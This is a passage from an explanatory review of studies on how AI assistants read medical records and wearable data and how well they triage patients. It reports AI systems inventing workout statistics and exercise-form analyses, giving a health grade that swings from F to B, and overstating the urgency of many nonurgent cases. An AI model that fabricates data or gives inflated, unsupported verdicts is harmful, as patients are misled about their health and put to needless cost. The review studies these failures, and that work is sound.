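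The two studies differ in too many ways for a comparison to show which difference matters most. The Finnish study alone gives better evidence, because all its questions were about the same records. The models had their lowest average accuracy, 62.8%, when asked whether the patient had received drug treatment before surgery, which requires finding both events and comparing their dates. Individual models ranged from 4.7% to 98.7% on this question. On the seven easiest questions, average accuracy was between 88.9% and 93.7%.

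This matches the gap in BRIE between questions that need one source and questions that need several. It also suggests splitting a question into parts. The woman's doctor could ask for every eGFR result since last year, with its date, and then ask separately about her medications. Neither team tested whether this recovers the missing facts, but it would be easy to test.

### Patients' questions and cited evidence

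Both studies used questions that clinicians ask, whereas ArchEHR-QA uses questions from patients. It is a shared task, a competition in which teams build systems for the same data, and it ran for the second time in 2026. According to the organisers' call for entries, *ArchEHR-QA 2026* (CL4Health, 2026), answering patients' messages is a major part of clinicians' workload. Soni and Demner-Fushman (2026) report in *Overview of the ArchEHR-QA 2026 Shared Task* that 43 teams submitted 198 runs.

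The data consist of 167 cases, which *Yale-DM-Lab at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) describes in detail. Each has a patient's question, an excerpt from that patient's hospital notes with numbered sentences, and a clinician's answer with links to the sentences that support it. Teams could enter any of four tasks:

- rewrite the patient's message as a question of at most 15 words
- find the smallest set of sentences needed to answer it
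- write an answer of at most 75 words
- link each sentence of the clinician's answer to its evidence

Rewriting the message can go wrong before any search begins. Soni, Bittner and Demner-Fushman (2026), in *Reading Between the Lines*, had models shorten 140 patients' questions. The results were often too general or missed the point, and a few added medical details the patient had never mentioned. If the man with the sore back wrote a long message about his job, his pain and the ibuprofen in his cupboard, a model might reduce it to "What can help the patient's back pain?" A search for that question would be even less likely to find the warning about his kidneys.

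*UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (Arvan, Haeri and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, built with GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, that came third at finding evidence. The model first wrote several possible answers with citations, then selected the sentences those answers needed. Arvan and colleagues reasoned that it is easier to judge whether a sentence supports a particular answer than whether it is relevant in general. They ran seven versions and kept a sentence if at least four selected it.

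The system found 67.0% of the sentences that the task's annotators had marked as essential, and 59.3% of the sentences it chose were essential. The competition combines these two figures into one score, F1:

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}=\frac{2\times 59.3\times 67.0}{59.3+67.0}=62.9$$

The model missed a third of the essential sentences even though its prompt contained the whole excerpt, so a retrieval failure can't explain the misses. This supports the finding from BRIE that supplying the right text solves only part of the problem. The precision figure understates the model's performance because some of the extra sentences were useful but not essential. Counting those as correct raises precision to 74.3%.

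The systems did better at linking a finished answer to its evidence. The five teams on the official leaderboard had a precision of 82% to 88% and a recall of 71% to 78%. Their systems were given a clinician's answer, so they only had to find support for statements that were already right. Even then, 12% to 18% of their links were wrong. A patient who checks an answer through one of those links would find a sentence that doesn't support it, and might wrongly conclude the answer was made up.

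The scores for the written answers are harder to interpret. Arvan and colleagues averaged 31.9 out of 100, which put them ninth, but the scores mainly measure how closely an answer matches the clinician's wording and medical terms. A wrong answer that copies most of the clinician's words can score higher than a correct one worded differently, so the scores don't measure how many answers would have misled a patient.

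Arvan and colleagues also compared the style of their system's answers with that of the clinicians' answers in 20 cases. Both were around 73 words long. On the Flesch-Kincaid scale, which estimates the US school grade needed to understand a text, the clinicians' answers scored 10.7 and the model's scored 13.9, which is college level. Adding a separate step to rewrite the draft in a clinician's style lowered the model's score to 12.5, still almost two grades above the clinicians'.

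## How well do assistants interpret wearable data?

Suppose the 35-year-old man who runs at lunchtime asks an assistant, "Is my heart healthy?" His watch recorded an average resting heart rate of 61 last year and 65 this year. The assistant has to calculate the rise of four beats a minute and know what it means medically. A resting rate of 65 is ordinary for an adult, and a few extra beats can come from poor sleep, a cold, less training or a new watch. The assistant should also judge his heart health only if the data support a judgment, and these data don't, because his risk of heart disease depends much more on things like his blood pressure, his cholesterol and whether he smokes.

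Arithmetic is the easiest part to test because a data scientist can work out the right answer. For tasks like grading someone's heart health, researchers mostly ask experts or users what they think of the assistant's answers, because the right grade can't be calculated.

### Google's Personal Health Agent

Google's Personal Health Agent is a research prototype built on Gemini 2.0 models, and it has three specialist agents. A data-science agent plans and runs calculations. A domain-expert agent consults medical sources and interprets the results. A coaching agent asks about the user's goals and suggests what to do. A coordinator chooses one agent to lead each answer and the others to help, and the lead agent checks the draft for gaps before the user sees it. Google states in *The anatomy of a personal health agent* that the work does not describe any product.

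The test data came from 1,165 people who agreed to share their Fitbit readings, fill in questionnaires and have a blood test. Clinicians identified the ten most common health profiles in this group, and the researchers chose five people at random from each profile. These 50 "personas" were real people's data, to which the researchers later added invented background stories.

### Plans and code

An assistant has to turn a vague question into a precise one before it can calculate anything. For example, "Am I getting fitter?" might become a comparison of average resting heart rate and daily steps over the past three months. The data-science agent wrote analysis plans like this for 99 questions. A separate Gemini model scored the plans using a checklist that data scientists had helped write, and its scores agreed closely with those of human experts. The agent earned 75.6% of the points, compared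 with 53.7% for Gemini 2.0 Flash on its own.

| Part of the plan | Gemini 2.0 Flash alone | Data-science agent |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable time period | 70.7% | 96.0% |
| Correct handling of the data | 59.8% | 68.2% |
| Check for enough data | 5.3% | 66.5% |
| Suitable statistics | 81.3% | 79.8% |
| Fit with the question | 71.7% | 85.9% |

More than three quarters of the total gain came from checking whether there was enough data, which Gemini alone almost never did. If the man wore his watch on only twelve nights last year, a rise of four beats could easily be chance. A program without the check would still return two averages, which would look as reliable as averages from 300 nights. The agent still lost a third of the points for this check.

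To test the code, seven data scientists wrote 173 checks for programs answering 25 of the questions, including cases with very little data. The agent's programs passed 75.5% of the checks at the first attempt, compared with 58.4% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. With up to five attempts, the agent reached 79.0%. Most of the improvement over Gemini came from fewer data-handling errors, such as joining two tables wrongly, which fell from 25.4% to 11.0%. Calculation errors were rarer and did not differ significantly between the two systems.

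These programs started from plans that experts had rated highly and rewritten as exact specifications. In normal use, the code would follow the agent's own plan, including any mistakes, so the agent probably gets the correct number for fewer than 79% of open questions.

Gemini 2.0 is now several generations old, so the scores are better evidence of the value of planning than of how well current models perform. GPT-5.4, a newer model, still got more than a quarter of the questions wrong in the multiple-choice test by Lee and colleagues, even with access to Python. A multiple-choice test also can't measure how a model answers a question like "Is my heart healthy?", where the best answer may be that the watch data isn't enough to know.

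### Physicians' ratings of health summaries

To test medical interpretation, the researchers asked the domain-expert agent and Gemini 2.0 Pro to summarise the health of 30 of the personas. Both systems received survey answers, averages from 90 days of wearable data and a laboratory report. Five physicians compared the summaries without knowing which system wrote each one, and answered a list of yes-or-no questions.

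| Share of "yes" ratings | Gemini 2.0 Pro alone | Domain-expert agent |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights the most important findings | 73.8% | 96.4% |
| Connects different kinds of data | 50.0% | 79.4% |
| Summarises clearly and fully | 64.2% | 96.4% |
| Gives relevant, working references | 42.7% | 77.6% |

The physicians rated about 65% of the agent's summaries as useful before a doctor's appointment, compared with 30% of Gemini's. They rated 20% of the agent's summaries as not useful.

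Some of this gap probably comes from the instructions. Gemini had a three-sentence system prompt with instructions to act as a health expert and think step by step. The agent's prompt was several pages long and included instructions to cover the most important areas of concern, connect wearable data with blood tests, define every medical term and cite its sources. These instructions closely matched what the physicians then scored. The agent could also search the web. A fairer comparison would have given Gemini the same instructions and shown how much the agent's more elaborate design adds.

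The size of the gap also depends on what a test measures. On 2,145 multiple-choice questions from medical and fitness exams, the agent scored 83.6% and Gemini 81.8%. So Gemini already had most of the knowledge, but nothing led it to apply that knowledge to all of a person's data.

Seventeen ordinary users rated answers to another 50 questions, and the agent scored 96.9% for "trustworthiness" against Gemini's 38.7%. The raters' instructions defined trustworthiness as whether the statistics in an answer appeared in the sources it cited, so an answer could score well and still draw the wrong conclusion about the person. Gemini scored slightly higher on whether answers used the person's own details, with 98.6% against the agent's 95.6%.

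An agent can interpret a test result correctly and then treat it as a diagnosis. In one of the published conversations, a 19-year-old asks whether to worry about an HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar) of 6.2%. The agent correctly places this in the prediabetes range, 5.7% to 6.4%. In the next paragraph it refers to "your prediabetes diagnosis", although the user has mentioned only a test result. It does then recommend seeing a healthcare provider.

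### "Safety gaps" in 17% of summaries

In October 2026, Becker's Hospital Review covered a *Nature* study of a Google health agent. *Google's health AI agent tops Gemini but carries safety gaps* (Diaz, 2026) reports that the agent did better than Gemini on personal health tasks but had safety gaps in 17% of its summaries.

This is probably the Personal Health Agent. The developer, the comparison with Gemini and the use of health summaries all match, and five of 30 summaries would be 17%. But that match could be a coincidence.

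The meaning of the figure depends on what counted as a gap and who decided. If the judges were the five physicians in the 2025 work, they had a scale for this. Each physician assumed that the user would believe the summary and act on it, then rated the worst harm that could follow:

- none
- mild, meaning temporary harm that might need treatment but not a hospital stay
- moderate, meaning serious but reversible harm
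- severe, meaning permanent injury or death

The physicians also rated how likely the harm was, from "very unlikely" to "highly likely". A summary that might rarely cause a week of unnecessary worry could count as a gap, as could one that would often put someone in hospital. The 2025 paper describes the physicians' view of the agent's safety as highly favourable, which is compatible with a 17% rate if the harm from most gaps was mild and unlikely. The figure does not mean that the agent harms 17% of its users, and it would be hard to judge without Gemini's rate on the same summaries.

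### Whole conversations

The researchers also tested the three agents together. A Gemini model played each of the 50 personas in a conversation with the Personal Health Agent and with two other systems built on Gemini 2.0 Pro. One was a new version of PHIA, the single agent that writes code to analyse wearable data. The other used the same three agents as the Personal Health Agent, but all three answered every question in parallel and a coordinator merged the results. Twenty ordinary users and five health experts, mostly fitness specialists, read the 150 conversations and ranked the systems.

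| Ranked best | Ordinary users, overall | Health experts, response quality |
|---|---|---|
| Personal Health Agent | 48.7% | 80.0% |
| Three agents at once | 24.8% | 15.6% |
| PHIA | 26.5% | 4.4% |

Experts and ordinary users both preferred the Personal Health Agent, but ordinary users saw much less difference between the systems. They liked PHIA about as much as the three agents answering at once, while the experts ranked PHIA last in two thirds of cases. This is a reason to be careful with user ratings of any health assistant, since people without training can tell whether an answer is clear and friendly but often don't notice that its analysis is shallow.

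The results have other limits. A language model played the users and ended each conversation when it judged that the users' needs had been met. A real person might have got bored or left out something important. The experts were coaches rather than physicians, so their preference is weak evidence of medical safety. The Personal Health Agent also took an average of 205 seconds to reply, compared with 36 for PHIA, which is longer than many people would wait for an answer about their sleep.

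In an earlier test, 31 people generally preferred the coaching agent to a plain Gemini coach. But they and the experts rated the Gemini coach higher for measuring progress, so the researchers changed the agent's instructions before adding it to the full system.

### Ten years of Apple Watch data

None of these tests included a request for an overall grade, which a user might naturally want. In January 2026, a Washington Post columnist gave the early version of Health in ChatGPT data on 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements, and asked for simple scores for heart health and longevity. The Philadelphia Inquirer reprinted the column as *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data*.

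ChatGPT gave an F. When the reporter questioned this, it apologised and called the grades a "blunt, heuristic readout from device-only data". It offered a more useful score if the reporter connected medical records too. With the records, which included blood pressure and cholesterol, the grade rose to a D.

The reporter's own doctor disagreed with the grade, and put the reporter's risk of a heart attack so low that an insurer probably wouldn't pay for another fitness test to disprove it. The cardiologist Eric Topol, who studies AI in medicine, called ChatGPT's analysis "baseless". The doctor did order new blood work, partly to measure lipoprotein(a), a particle that raises the risk of heart disease at high levels. Neither ChatGPT nor Claude, which the reporter also tried, had suggested this.

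Claude gave a C. It was less alarming, but it relied on some of the same weak evidence.

One user's experience can't show how often such grades are wrong. But the reporter also asked ChatGPT the same question several times, and the grades ranged from F to B. Since the reporter's heart had not changed between conversations, most of those grades must have been wrong, whatever the correct grade was. Claude's grades varied less, from C to B minus.

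ChatGPT's unreliable results seem to have been partly due to the data it left out. It sometimes omitted the reporter's age, gender and recent vital signs, and it didn't always use the blood tests it had access to.

The other cause of the bad grade was the weight ChatGPT gave to rough measurements. It based much of the grade on an estimate of VO2 max, a measure of fitness, and on heart-rate variability, the small differences in time between heartbeats, which Topol considers too imprecise to be the main evidence. The reporter's recorded resting heart rate also jumped with each new watch. ChatGPT had earlier cited a "notable increase" in it as a reason to see a doctor, without considering that the watches might measure differently.

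ChatGPT did better with narrower requests. The reporter liked its charts and its answer about how activity had changed after having children. Those requests mostly needed arithmetic, but the data couldn't support the judgement required for a letter grade.

### What a watch can tell about VO2 max

VO2 max is the most oxygen a person's body can use during hard exercise, usually given in millilitres per kilogram of body weight per minute. To measure it, a laboratory has the person run on a treadmill until they can't continue, wearing a mask that analyses their breath. A watch can't measure oxygen use, so it estimates VO2 max from data such as speed and heart rate. This is possible because a fitter person can run at a given speed with a lower heart rate.

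A simplified calculation shows why the result is uncertain. It is not Apple's method, but it uses the same basic idea:

$$\text{VO}_2\text{max}\approx 3.5+(V-3.5)\cdot\frac{m-r}{h-r}$$

Here *V* is the oxygen normally needed to run at a certain speed, *h* is the heart rate at that speed, *r* is the person's resting heart rate and *m* is their maximum. The figure 3.5 is roughly the oxygen the body uses at rest.

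Suppose the man runs on flat ground at about 9.5 kilometres an hour, which takes roughly 35 millilitres of oxygen per kilogram per minute. His heart rate is 150, and his resting rate is 65. The watch has no measurement of his maximum heart rate, so it subtracts his age from 220 and gets 185. This gives an estimated VO2 max of 48.0. But this rule of thumb for maximum heart rate is often wrong by ten beats or more. If his true maximum is 175, his VO2 max is only 44.3.

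Six months later, after regular training, he runs at the same speed with a heart rate of 142:

| | First run | Six months later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch's estimate, assuming a maximum of 185 | 48.0 | 52.6 | +9.6% |
| With his true maximum of 175 | 44.3 | 48.5 | +9.6% |

Both of the watch's fitness estimates are wrong, but by about the same proportion, so they show the improvement correctly. Such estimates are therefore better for tracking a trend than for making a diagnosis. To tell someone that their fitness is poor, an assistant has to compare the estimate with a fixed limit, and the full error affects that comparison.

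According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, independent researchers found that Apple's VO2 max estimates can run low by an average of 13%. At that rate, someone with a true VO2 max of 40 would see about 35 on the watch and might drop into a lower fitness category. Even an accurate low value would be a sign of poor fitness but would not be enough to diagnose heart disease.

Trends can also mislead if the error changes over time. Beta-blockers, a common group of heart drugs, lower the heart rate during exercise. If the man started taking one, the formula would show him getting fitter even without any training. Heat, hills and a new watch can also shift the estimate. As the jumps in the reporter's resting heart rate show, an assistant that reports a trend should check whether the device has changed. It should also ask about new medication.

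### What the companies replied

OpenAI said it couldn't reproduce the wide swings in the grades. It said ChatGPT may weigh connected data sources slightly differently from one conversation to the next, and that it was working on more stable answers before the wider release. Slightly different weighting might change a C to a C plus, but it hardly explains a change from F to B, which the omitted age and blood tests explain better. OpenAI also said it had built custom code to help ChatGPT organise health data and put them in context.

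Anthropic said that chatbots' answers naturally vary, that it has no special health version of Claude, and that Claude can offer general context for health data but not personalised clinical analysis. Apple said that it had not worked directly with either company on these products, that researchers had validated its fitness measures, and that it keeps improving its heart-rate measurements. Those improvements may explain some of the jumps between watches.

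Both AI companies stress that their assistants don't diagnose and are meant to help people prepare for appointments or plan exercise. That is a reasonable purpose, but giving someone an F for heart health doesn't fit it well. Both assistants declined to estimate the age at which the reporter might die, so they could also have declined to grade the reporter's heart health, and offered instead to show the trends and list what a doctor would need to know.

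Topol argued that a reliable analysis would need a dedicated model that accounts for noise in the data and links the data to people's later health. Google has since built a model that partly fits this description, which Liu and McDuff (2026) present in *SensorFM*. Google trained it on more than a trillion minutes of sensor data from five million people and applied it to 35 health prediction tasks. Liu and McDuff propose it as a source of evidence for the Personal Health Agent, which could then use the model's predictions instead of having a language model guess what a heart-rate pattern means.

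Google's agent doesn't yet meet Topol's standard. The Decoder reports that many of the health markers came from questionnaires, medication records or users' own statements, and that doctors had not confirmed them. Google's researchers used only Fitbit and Pixel Watch data, and they tested the agent on single answers, without follow-up questions.

### Complaints about Google Health

Google also sells a health coach to the public in its Google Health app. *How we are building the personal health coach* (Patel and Thng, 2025) describes the coach as built with Gemini models and "grounded in science and informed by expert oversight". The results for the Personal Health Agent don't apply to this product, although the two have a similar purpose.

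Some users have reported serious mistakes. TechRadar's *'Nonstop lies from the AI'*, from August 2026, describes complaints that the coach made up workouts. One Fitbit Inspire user received an analysis of their exercise form, which the device can't measure, and wrote, "All of these stats are made up." TechRadar's *'This is a neverending fight'* reports that users have since also found incorrect nutrition facts in food tracking.

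If these reports are accurate, the mistakes had different causes. An invented workout or analysis of exercise form is a hallucination, and software could catch many of them by checking whether the user's device has the necessary sensor. A wrong calorie count for a real meal may come from a bad entry in a food database. The assistant could then add up the day's calories correctly and still tell someone trying to lose weight that they had eaten too little.

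In *I like Google Health's biggest features of 2026, but I don't trust them*, Boxall (2026) tried the app's newer health features for several weeks and found that they could do more harm than good and were sometimes useless in a conversation with a professional. In *ChatGPT Health told me I'm pregnant (I'm not)*, published in July 2026, a Tom's Guide reporter describes being wrongly told of a pregnancy.

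These anecdotes don't show how often the coach's summaries are wrong. People whose workouts it summarised correctly had little reason to post about it, and nobody has counted how many summaries the complaints came from. Google could measure the error rate by comparing a random sample of summaries with the workouts users' devices recorded.

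## Does patient data improve advice on how urgently to seek care?

Triage is deciding how soon a patient needs care. An assistant triages whenever it tells someone to rest at home, book an appointment or go to an emergency department. Undertriage means advising less urgent care than the patient needs, which can delay lifesaving treatment. Overtriage means advising more urgent care than necessary, which is usually less dangerous but wastes people's time and money and fills waiting rooms.

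When researchers gave ChatGPT the same cases with and without test results, adding the results greatly improved its advice for minor problems but not for emergencies. A negative strep test, for example, makes it safer to tell someone with a sore throat to stay at home.

### The ChatGPT Health test

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026), Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested the first version of Health in ChatGPT between 9 and 11 January, within days of its launch. That version ran on GPT-5 mini, a small reasoning model.

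The researchers wrote 30 scenarios from 21 fields of medicine, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and medical history. The other added measurements and findings, such as vital signs, laboratory values and the results of a physical examination. This made 60 cases, and each had 16 variants, which differed in four details:

- whether the patient was Black or white
- whether the patient was a man or a woman
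- whether someone had played the symptoms down or raised a false alarm
- whether something, such as a lack of insurance, made it hard to get care

The study collected 960 answers, each from a new conversation. Every prompt asked for a short explanation, a confidence rating and one of four letters: A for monitoring at home, B for seeing a doctor within weeks, C for seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and D for going to the emergency department now. Three physicians set the correct level for each case using published guidelines, and they agreed closely. Half of the cases had a single correct level, and the rest were borderline, so either of two neighbouring levels counted as correct.

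The researchers typed all the data into the message. In the longer prompt, they wrote that the results had "just posted to my patient portal", but they gave ChatGPT no connected record and told it to use only the message. The test therefore covers only two links of the error chain, reading and medical inference. With a real record, ChatGPT might also have missed the right result or relied on an outdated one.

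### Where the results helped

The table covers the 480 answers to cases with a single correct level of urgency. The counts were calculated from the percentages in Ramaswamy and colleagues' supplementary tables.

| Correct level | Right answers without data | Right answers with data |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 3 of 64 | 42 of 64 |
| See a doctor within weeks | 57 of 64 | 62 of 64 |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 54 of 80 | 69 of 80 |
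| Emergency department | 17 of 32 | 14 of 32 |
| All | 131 of 240 (54.6%) | 187 of 240 (77.9%) |

With patient data, ChatGPT gave 56 more correct answers, a rise in accuracy of 23 percentage points. Of those answers, 39 were for patients who could safely stay at home. ChatGPT overstated the urgency of 95.3% of these nonurgent cases without data and 34.4% with data. Most of the errors were one level too high, and it sent none of these patients to an emergency department.

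In one scenario, a 24-year-old had a sore throat and a slight fever. Given only the symptoms, ChatGPT advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in 13 of 16 answers, often because the patient might need a strep test. When the message included a negative strep test and a normal white blood cell count, ChatGPT advised staying at home in all 16 answers.

Including test results does improve the advice, but the way the researchers built the cases probably exaggerates the benefit. They made a second version of each case by removing the test results, and kept the same urgency level as the correct answer. ChatGPT then lost points on the second version for advising a test whose result was in the first, though a patient who hasn't had the test might find that advice reasonable.

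### Asthma and diabetic ketoacidosis

Only two of the scenarios with a single correct level were emergencies. One was a worsening asthma attack, and the other was diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic.

| Emergency | Undertriaged without data | Undertriaged with data |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 15 of 16 | 13 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 0 of 16 | 5 of 16 |
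| Both | 15 of 32 (46.9%) | 18 of 32 (56.2%) |

Adding the data made ChatGPT's advice slightly better for asthma and worse for ketoacidosis. Overall, three more answers recommended less urgent care than the patient needed with the data than without it. This difference is not statistically significant (P = 0.62), because a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 62% of the time if the data had no effect.

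The ketoacidosis counts look less like chance. If the data had made no difference, all five errors would have fallen in the same version only about 4% of the time. But that calculation assumes the 16 answers are independent, when they all respond to variants of one patient's story, and this scenario was singled out after the fact because its result was more striking. The counts are a good reason to test more patients with ketoacidosis, but weak evidence that laboratory results make emergency advice worse in general.

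Four of the five errors involved a Black patient, but that is also too few to draw a conclusion from. Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect of race across the urgent and emergency cases.

### How mild-looking results can mislead

The patient with ketoacidosis was 23 and had type 1 diabetes. He was very thirsty and slightly sick, but alert and able to keep down sips of water. Without enough insulin, the body burns fat and releases acids called ketones into the blood. His ketone level was 2.8, seven times the upper limit of normal, and his glucose was more than three times its own upper limit. But his blood pH was 7.31, only just below the normal range of 7.35 to 7.45, and his potassium and creatinine (a measure of kidney function) were normal.

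A pH of 7.31 may only mean that the patient came in early. Without insulin and fluids, the acid keeps building up, and he could be dangerously ill within hours. The normal potassium is misleading too. A lack of insulin moves potassium out of the cells into the blood, so the blood level can look normal when the body as a whole is short of it. Insulin then moves it back into the cells, and the blood level can drop sharply, which is one reason hospitals monitor these patients closely.

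In its wrong answers, ChatGPT usually recognised early or mild ketoacidosis. It then described the potassium and creatinine as "currently okay, which is reassuring" and advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. When given only the symptoms, it had no normal values to cite and advised going to the emergency department every time.

The asthma patient had been wheezing for 12 hours and had used a rescue inhaler four times with only partial relief. His carbon dioxide level was only about one point above normal, at 46, but he was taking 22 breaths a minute, and breathing that fast should have brought it below normal. A normal or slightly raised level during a bad attack suggests that the patient is tiring and may soon be unable to breathe well enough.

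In one explanation, ChatGPT described the carbon dioxide level as "an early sign you're not ventilating well". But its answers also mentioned that the patient could still speak in full sentences, and nearly all advised waiting for an appointment.

A laboratory's normal range describes healthy people, so it can't show whether a value is normal for someone who is gasping for air. A single set of results doesn't show how quickly a patient is getting worse, either. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that ChatGPT failed when urgency depended on how an illness was likely to progress. In their published replies to peer reviewers, they also suggest that it may "anchor on reassuring normal values" in emergencies. ChatGPT's answers are consistent with this, although a model's written explanation doesn't prove what caused its choice.

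Other systems can use the same results better. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, gave the same 960 prompts to OpenEvidence, a tool for physicians that searches the medical literature. It undertriaged 25% of emergencies without the results and none with them. Even with the results, it overtriaged 57.8% of nonurgent cases. It was more cautious than ChatGPT on both kinds of case.

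### The missing crisis banner

Normal results also seemed to affect a safety feature. When ChatGPT Health detected a risk of suicide, it was supposed to show a "Help is available" banner with a link to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline. In one scenario, a 27-year-old sought help for suicidal thoughts and had thought of a method. The banner appeared in all 16 answers when the message contained only symptoms and history, but in none when it also contained normal laboratory results.

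The results were for thyroid function, blood cells and basic blood chemistry. These tests can help a doctor look for a physical cause of low mood, but they don't show whether someone is in immediate danger. ChatGPT advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours in both versions, so it didn't miss the problem entirely, but it didn't give the patient in the second version the link to immediate help.

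A reviewer asked whether this would happen in other cases, so the researchers tested more on 27 January, for a total of seven scenarios and 224 answers. The pattern did not hold in all of them. In one of the other scenarios, the banner appeared in all 16 answers with results and only 7 of 16 without, and in four scenarios it never appeared. Across all seven, it appeared in 18 of 112 answers with results and 23 of 112 without.

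In the wider test, 10 of the 14 versions never triggered the banner, although every one described suicidal thoughts. The researchers told the reviewers that they had found no systematic link between laboratory results and the banner. Users can't predict when it will appear, which is arguably worse for them than if laboratory results generally suppressed it.

In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), senior author Girish Nadkarni describes the alert banners as "inverted relative to clinical risk", but the evidence for this is limited. A banner appeared in 16 of 96 answers to people who had a suicide method in mind and 23 of 96 answers to people with active suicidal thoughts but no method. Each total comes from a single scenario, so a different choice of scenarios could have reversed the order.

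### What the 52% rests on

Most news coverage of the test led with the finding that ChatGPT Health undertriaged 52% of emergencies (33 of 64 answers). Of those 33 answers, 28 came from the asthma scenario. With a different second scenario, the undertriage rate could have been anywhere from 44% to 94%.

The undertriage rate depends heavily on which emergencies are tested. The researchers also tested four textbook emergencies: stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the main artery from the heart. ChatGPT sent the patient to the emergency department in all 128 answers. Adding these to the original 64 would lower the undertriage rate from 52% to 17%. Neither figure gives the rate for real patients, who don't arrive in those proportions, but ChatGPT clearly recognised some emergencies far better than others.

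One of the peer reviewers made a related objection to the 960 answers. If changing the patient's race or insurance hardly affects the advice, 16 variants of a case are more like one test repeated 16 times than 16 separate tests. The number of scenarios is therefore a better guide to the strength of the evidence, and there were only two emergency scenarios.

Another problem was that the prompt told ChatGPT to answer with A, B, C or D, even if it would normally ask clarifying questions first. Someone who asks ChatGPT about an asthma attack doesn't set these restrictions. A reviewer suggested letting it answer freely and sorting the answers into levels of urgency afterwards.

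Ramaswamy and colleagues kept the letters because they make answers easy to score consistently, and added the issue to the paper's limitations. They also argued that ChatGPT would be unlikely to do better with real users, who leave things out, than with complete, well-organised cases.

OpenAI also objected to the design. Its spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that it "does not reflect how health conversations in ChatGPT typically unfold". According to eWeek's *Would ChatGPT Health Recognize Your Medical Emergency?*, the company told CNBC that users are meant to add context over an ongoing conversation. That is a fair description of how people use ChatGPT, but it doesn't show that the asthma patient would have received better advice in a conversation.

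### Letters and free text

In March 2026, researchers at Macquarie University in Sydney tested this objection on other models because ChatGPT Health was not available in Australia. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) has since added a second study that changes the conclusion.

The first study used 17 new scenarios and five models. The models chose the right level 70.1% of the time when messages were written as a patient might write them and answers were unrestricted, compared with 63.6% under the exam-style rules. The difference was much larger in the asthma case. When the models had to answer with a letter, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency department in 4 of 25 runs, Gemini 3 Flash in 6, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in none. When they could answer in their own words, all three recommended emergency care in all 25 runs.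 Two Claude models got every run right in both formats.

The March version of the paper concluded that the format was to blame, "not model capability". But the scenarios were new, and the two conditions differed in more than the form of the answer. For the second study, the researchers ran the original 60 cases through six models. A physician checked that the versions in patients' words contained the same facts, and two language models sorted the free-text answers into the four levels.

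The last two columns of the table follow from the researchers' counts for each emergency.

| Question and answer | Correct, all cases | Emergencies undertriaged | With data | Without data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording, letter | 81.8% | 17% | 0% | 33% |
| Original wording, free text | 80.6% | 35% | 4% | 67% |
| Patient's wording, free text | 78.7% | 50% | 19% | 81% |
| Patient's wording, letter | 84.4% | 21% | 0% | 42% |

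This time, free text did slightly worse than the original prompt, and the best results came from prompts in a patient's wording that required the model to answer with a letter. Fraile Navarro and colleagues say their earlier claim does not hold in general. Requiring a letter can lower a model's score on one set of cases and raise it on another.

The 50% in the third row also needs some care, because the scale has no letter for "today". The two models that sorted the answers put all those counted as undertriage under C, care within 24 to 48 hours. But the answers on asthma and ketoacidosis without data typically told the patient to be seen that day. For ketoacidosis, they advised checking glucose and ketones immediately and going to the emergency department if the levels were high or the patient couldn't check them.

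Of all the free-text answers, 60% made the advice depend on something the patient still had to check or report. A physician who reviewed a sample of 23 answers rated 20 as safe, and did not agree that the asthma patient clearly needed an emergency department. Part of the dispute is therefore about medicine, and better prompts can't resolve that part.

In every format, the six models were much better at recognising the two emergencies when they had the results. With the original prompt, they missed none of the emergencies with the results and a third without them. ChatGPT Health showed the opposite pattern. The difference may be due to the smaller model behind ChatGPT Health or to OpenAI's instructions to it, but nobody outside the company can separate their effects.

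This comparison may still overstate the benefit of having data. Someone who knows they have type 1 diabetes would normally have a glucose meter at home. The version without data omitted their glucose reading and gave them no chance to provide it in response to a model's question.

### Psychiatric emergencies

In psychiatry, laboratory results and vital signs seldom determine how urgent a case is. Doctors rely mainly on what patients and their families tell them. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models judge urgency from such information. The 112 test cases, which GPT-5.4 wrote and a psychiatrist checked, included depression, psychosis, eating disorders and confusion. Most of the tests took place in March and April 2026.

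Each chatbot received one message, usually of more than 500 words, with everything it needed for the decision, and chose among four levels of urgency, from routine care to immediate assessment. The chatbots recommended care that was not urgent enough in 23 of 415 answers about emergencies, or 5.5%. Because the test included only 28 different emergencies, the true rate for cases like these could plausibly be anywhere from 1.8% to 15.9%.

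Fifty clinicians also rated the cases. For those that at least three quarters of the raters considered emergencies, the undertriage rate was 8.1%.

In all 23 errors, the chatbot advised an assessment within 24 to 48 hours. It had often recognised that the person was deteriorating badly or could no longer keep themselves safe, but justified the lower urgency by the absence of signs such as active suicidal intent or current violence. In the asthma answers, ChatGPT similarly gave too much weight to the patient's ability to speak in full sentences.

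The chatbots rated their confidence as high in all 23 errors, but they did so in 95.6% of all their answers. If someone picked 23 answers at random, there would be about a one in three chance that all of them had high confidence. The rating therefore doesn't help identify errors, and a developer can't catch these 23 by sending only the low-confidence answers to a person for review. Ramaswamy and colleagues found much the same for ChatGPT Health, whose average confidence was 79% when it was right and 76% when it was wrong.

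Of 786 wrong answers, 763 recommended more urgent care than the case needed (overtriage). For cases that needed an assessment within a week, the chatbots chose the right level only 19.6% of the time, which is worse than guessing. The clinicians agreed less about the middle levels, so some of these errors may be reasonable differences of opinion.

Answer format mattered little in the study by Weilnhammer and colleagues. The chatbots recognised 96.2% of emergencies when asked for a sentence of advice and 94.4% when asked for a letter.

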